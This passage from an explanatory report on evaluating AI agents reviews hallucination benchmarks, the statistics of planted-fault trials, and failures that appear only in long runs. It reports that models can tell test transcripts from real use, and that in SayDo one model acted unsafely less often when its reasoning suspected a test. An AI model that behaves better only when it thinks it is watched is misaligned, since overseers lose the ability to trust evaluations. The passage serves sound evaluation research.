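Published benchmarks test some of the same weaknesses with less work. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for actions that are unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it currently observes. They ran agents in simulated offices, websites and software projects, and froze the record just before a point where a mistake was likely. Each model then chose only the next action, and another language model judged it. In one case, an agent had to message Mark Johnson, but its click had failed and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike Chen. The agent assumed the click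 had worked and sent Mike the message about Mark's password.

Among the models with complete results, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. In cases like the failed click, where the environment had not changed as expected, it ranged from 20.5% to 56.4%. The judge's ratings matched human ratings only about 76% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also picked moments at which some agent had already been misled, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary work. Because each test stops after one action, it can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake at the next step.

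Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, avoid the need for a judge by using worlds whose true state a program always knows: grids with rooms and hazards, chess positions, and records of work at a computer's command line. The program can therefore mark every answer automatically. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the models, the first three of which reasoned before answering:

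| Model | Grid: reading what is visible | Grid: predicting consequences | Command line: reading what is visible | Command line: recognising missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 26.0% | 8.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% | 35.2% | 47.1% |

The last column covers questions that the record may not contain enough evidence to answer, so the right answer can be "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got only 0.1% of these questions wrong in the grid, so success in a simple world is a poor guide to success in a realistic one.

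Models also relied on text in the environment when it conflicted with what they could see. In one grid level, even strong models partly believed a signpost that contradicted their observations. In chess, adding a false one-line description beside the correct board raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. Accurate text could also increase errors. Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, made errors in 42.0% of cases on one level with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without it. An agent's own notes are also text, so a false note might override an observation in the same way, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

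The chess tests include a version of the replay test, in which the model has to keep track of a game without seeing the board. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 0% when it could reason first and 85.4% when it could not, so an evaluator should test an agent with the same settings it will have when deployed.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models invent objects when a household scene doesn't match the task. Its 2,574 test cases for two simulators were made by mentioning an absent object in the task, removing a needed object from the scene, renaming objects, or replacing the whole scene with an unrelated one. Replacing the scene did the most harm. In the VirtualHome simulator, it raised the share of nonexistent objects in GPT-4o's plans from 1.0% to 36.8%. Across the models, the share after this change ranged from 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57.1% for a small version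 of DeepSeek-R1.

Some of what HEAL counts as hallucination is harmless, such as writing "bucket" when the scene lists a "pail". But a plan without invented objects can still be wrong. A model asked to turn on a washing machine in a room without one planned to turn on the shower. HEAL scores only the goals a model writes down, and no robot carries them out.

MIRAGE-Bench and HEAL cover models released up to the first half of 2025, and HalluWorld goes up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. None includes the strongest models of late 2026, so their rates are out of date as estimates for a new agent, though their designs are still useful. Newer benchmarks mostly test how well models detect hallucinations in agents' records. *AgentHallu* tests whether models can find the step at which a hallucination began in 693 recorded runs, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also tests detection.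 Their results can help an evaluator choose an automated judge for a planted-fault test.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose an evaluator plants a silent fault in each of 300 independent trials and the agent catches it every time. If the agent's true rate of missing such faults is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% that is about 5%, so at 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out only miss rates above roughly 1%. For n trials without a miss, this upper limit is about 3/n.

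A rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent that runs for hours may meet many such faults. Over 100 of them, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate has to be under about 0.05%, and it takes about 5,800 trials without a failure to show that. A single failure in the original 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

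The calculation assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Kraishan's 58.8% detection rate for silent faults came from 374 trials on the same 24 tasks. Independent trials would give a 95% interval of about 54% to 64%. Allowing for the repeated tasks, he gives 45.7% to 71.2%, which is as wide as an interval from about 57 independent trials. With the same proportional loss of information, 300 trials would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and having no failures would rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%. An evaluator therefore learns more from 300 different tasks than from ten tasks repeated thirty times.

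### Tests that resemble training

Even 300 different tasks are a poor guide to real use if they resemble the agent's training. A robot trained and tested in the same simulator may depend on that simulator's mistakes. A language model may have seen a public benchmark, or may recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

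Models that can recognise a test when asked may also behave more safely because they suspect one. *SayDo* (2026), which has models control simulated robots in hazardous situations, gives some evidence of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If a model with these rates suspected a test in a fifth of its trials but never in real use, it would act unsafely 36% of the time in testing and 39% in real use. However, the suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard may make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more likely to act safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test but still took the unsafe action.

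An evaluator can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by planting faults in copies of its actual tasks, with the usual tools, files and interruptions, and by writing new faults for each round. Mixing these tests with many ordinary tasks also helps.

### Failures that appear only in long runs

Short tests can miss a failure completely. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent follows a hidden chain and learns each next step only by inspecting the current one. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four steps, 87% of those with eight steps and 13% of those with sixteen. If each step had the same independent chance of failure, the eight-step result would imply about 76% success at sixteen. The models were old and the task artificial, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for some newer models. Based on its results on short tasks, Qwen3 30B should have completed about 33%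 of long ones, but it completed 22.2%. An evaluator should therefore test at several lengths, including the one the agent will face in use, rather than extrapolate from short runs.

A single long run isn't enough either. An evaluator who watched only one of o3-mini's five runs in Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine simulation would probably have missed the one that collapsed.

Over the simulated year in *MerchantBench*, agents could gradually stop acting, check fewer things, or fail to respond to delayed feedback such as refunds and bad reviews. An evaluator who only counts false statements would miss these failures. To detect them, the evaluator can record how often the agent checks each important part of its situation and compare the start of the run with the end.

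It also helps to give an experienced agent and a new one the same short task. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents that had spent 30 hours in a simulated world did worse than new ones. One had written in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting that belief improved its score in a tower-building task.

Full-length runs take so long that an evaluator can rarely do hundreds of them. To run more tests in less time, an evaluator can also save the history and notes from a few long runs, start many copies from late points, and introduce a different fault into each. This tests whether an agent with a long history still notices contradictions. It can't show which other false beliefs the agent would have picked up in further full-length runs, and copies of one history are no more independent than repeated runs of one task.
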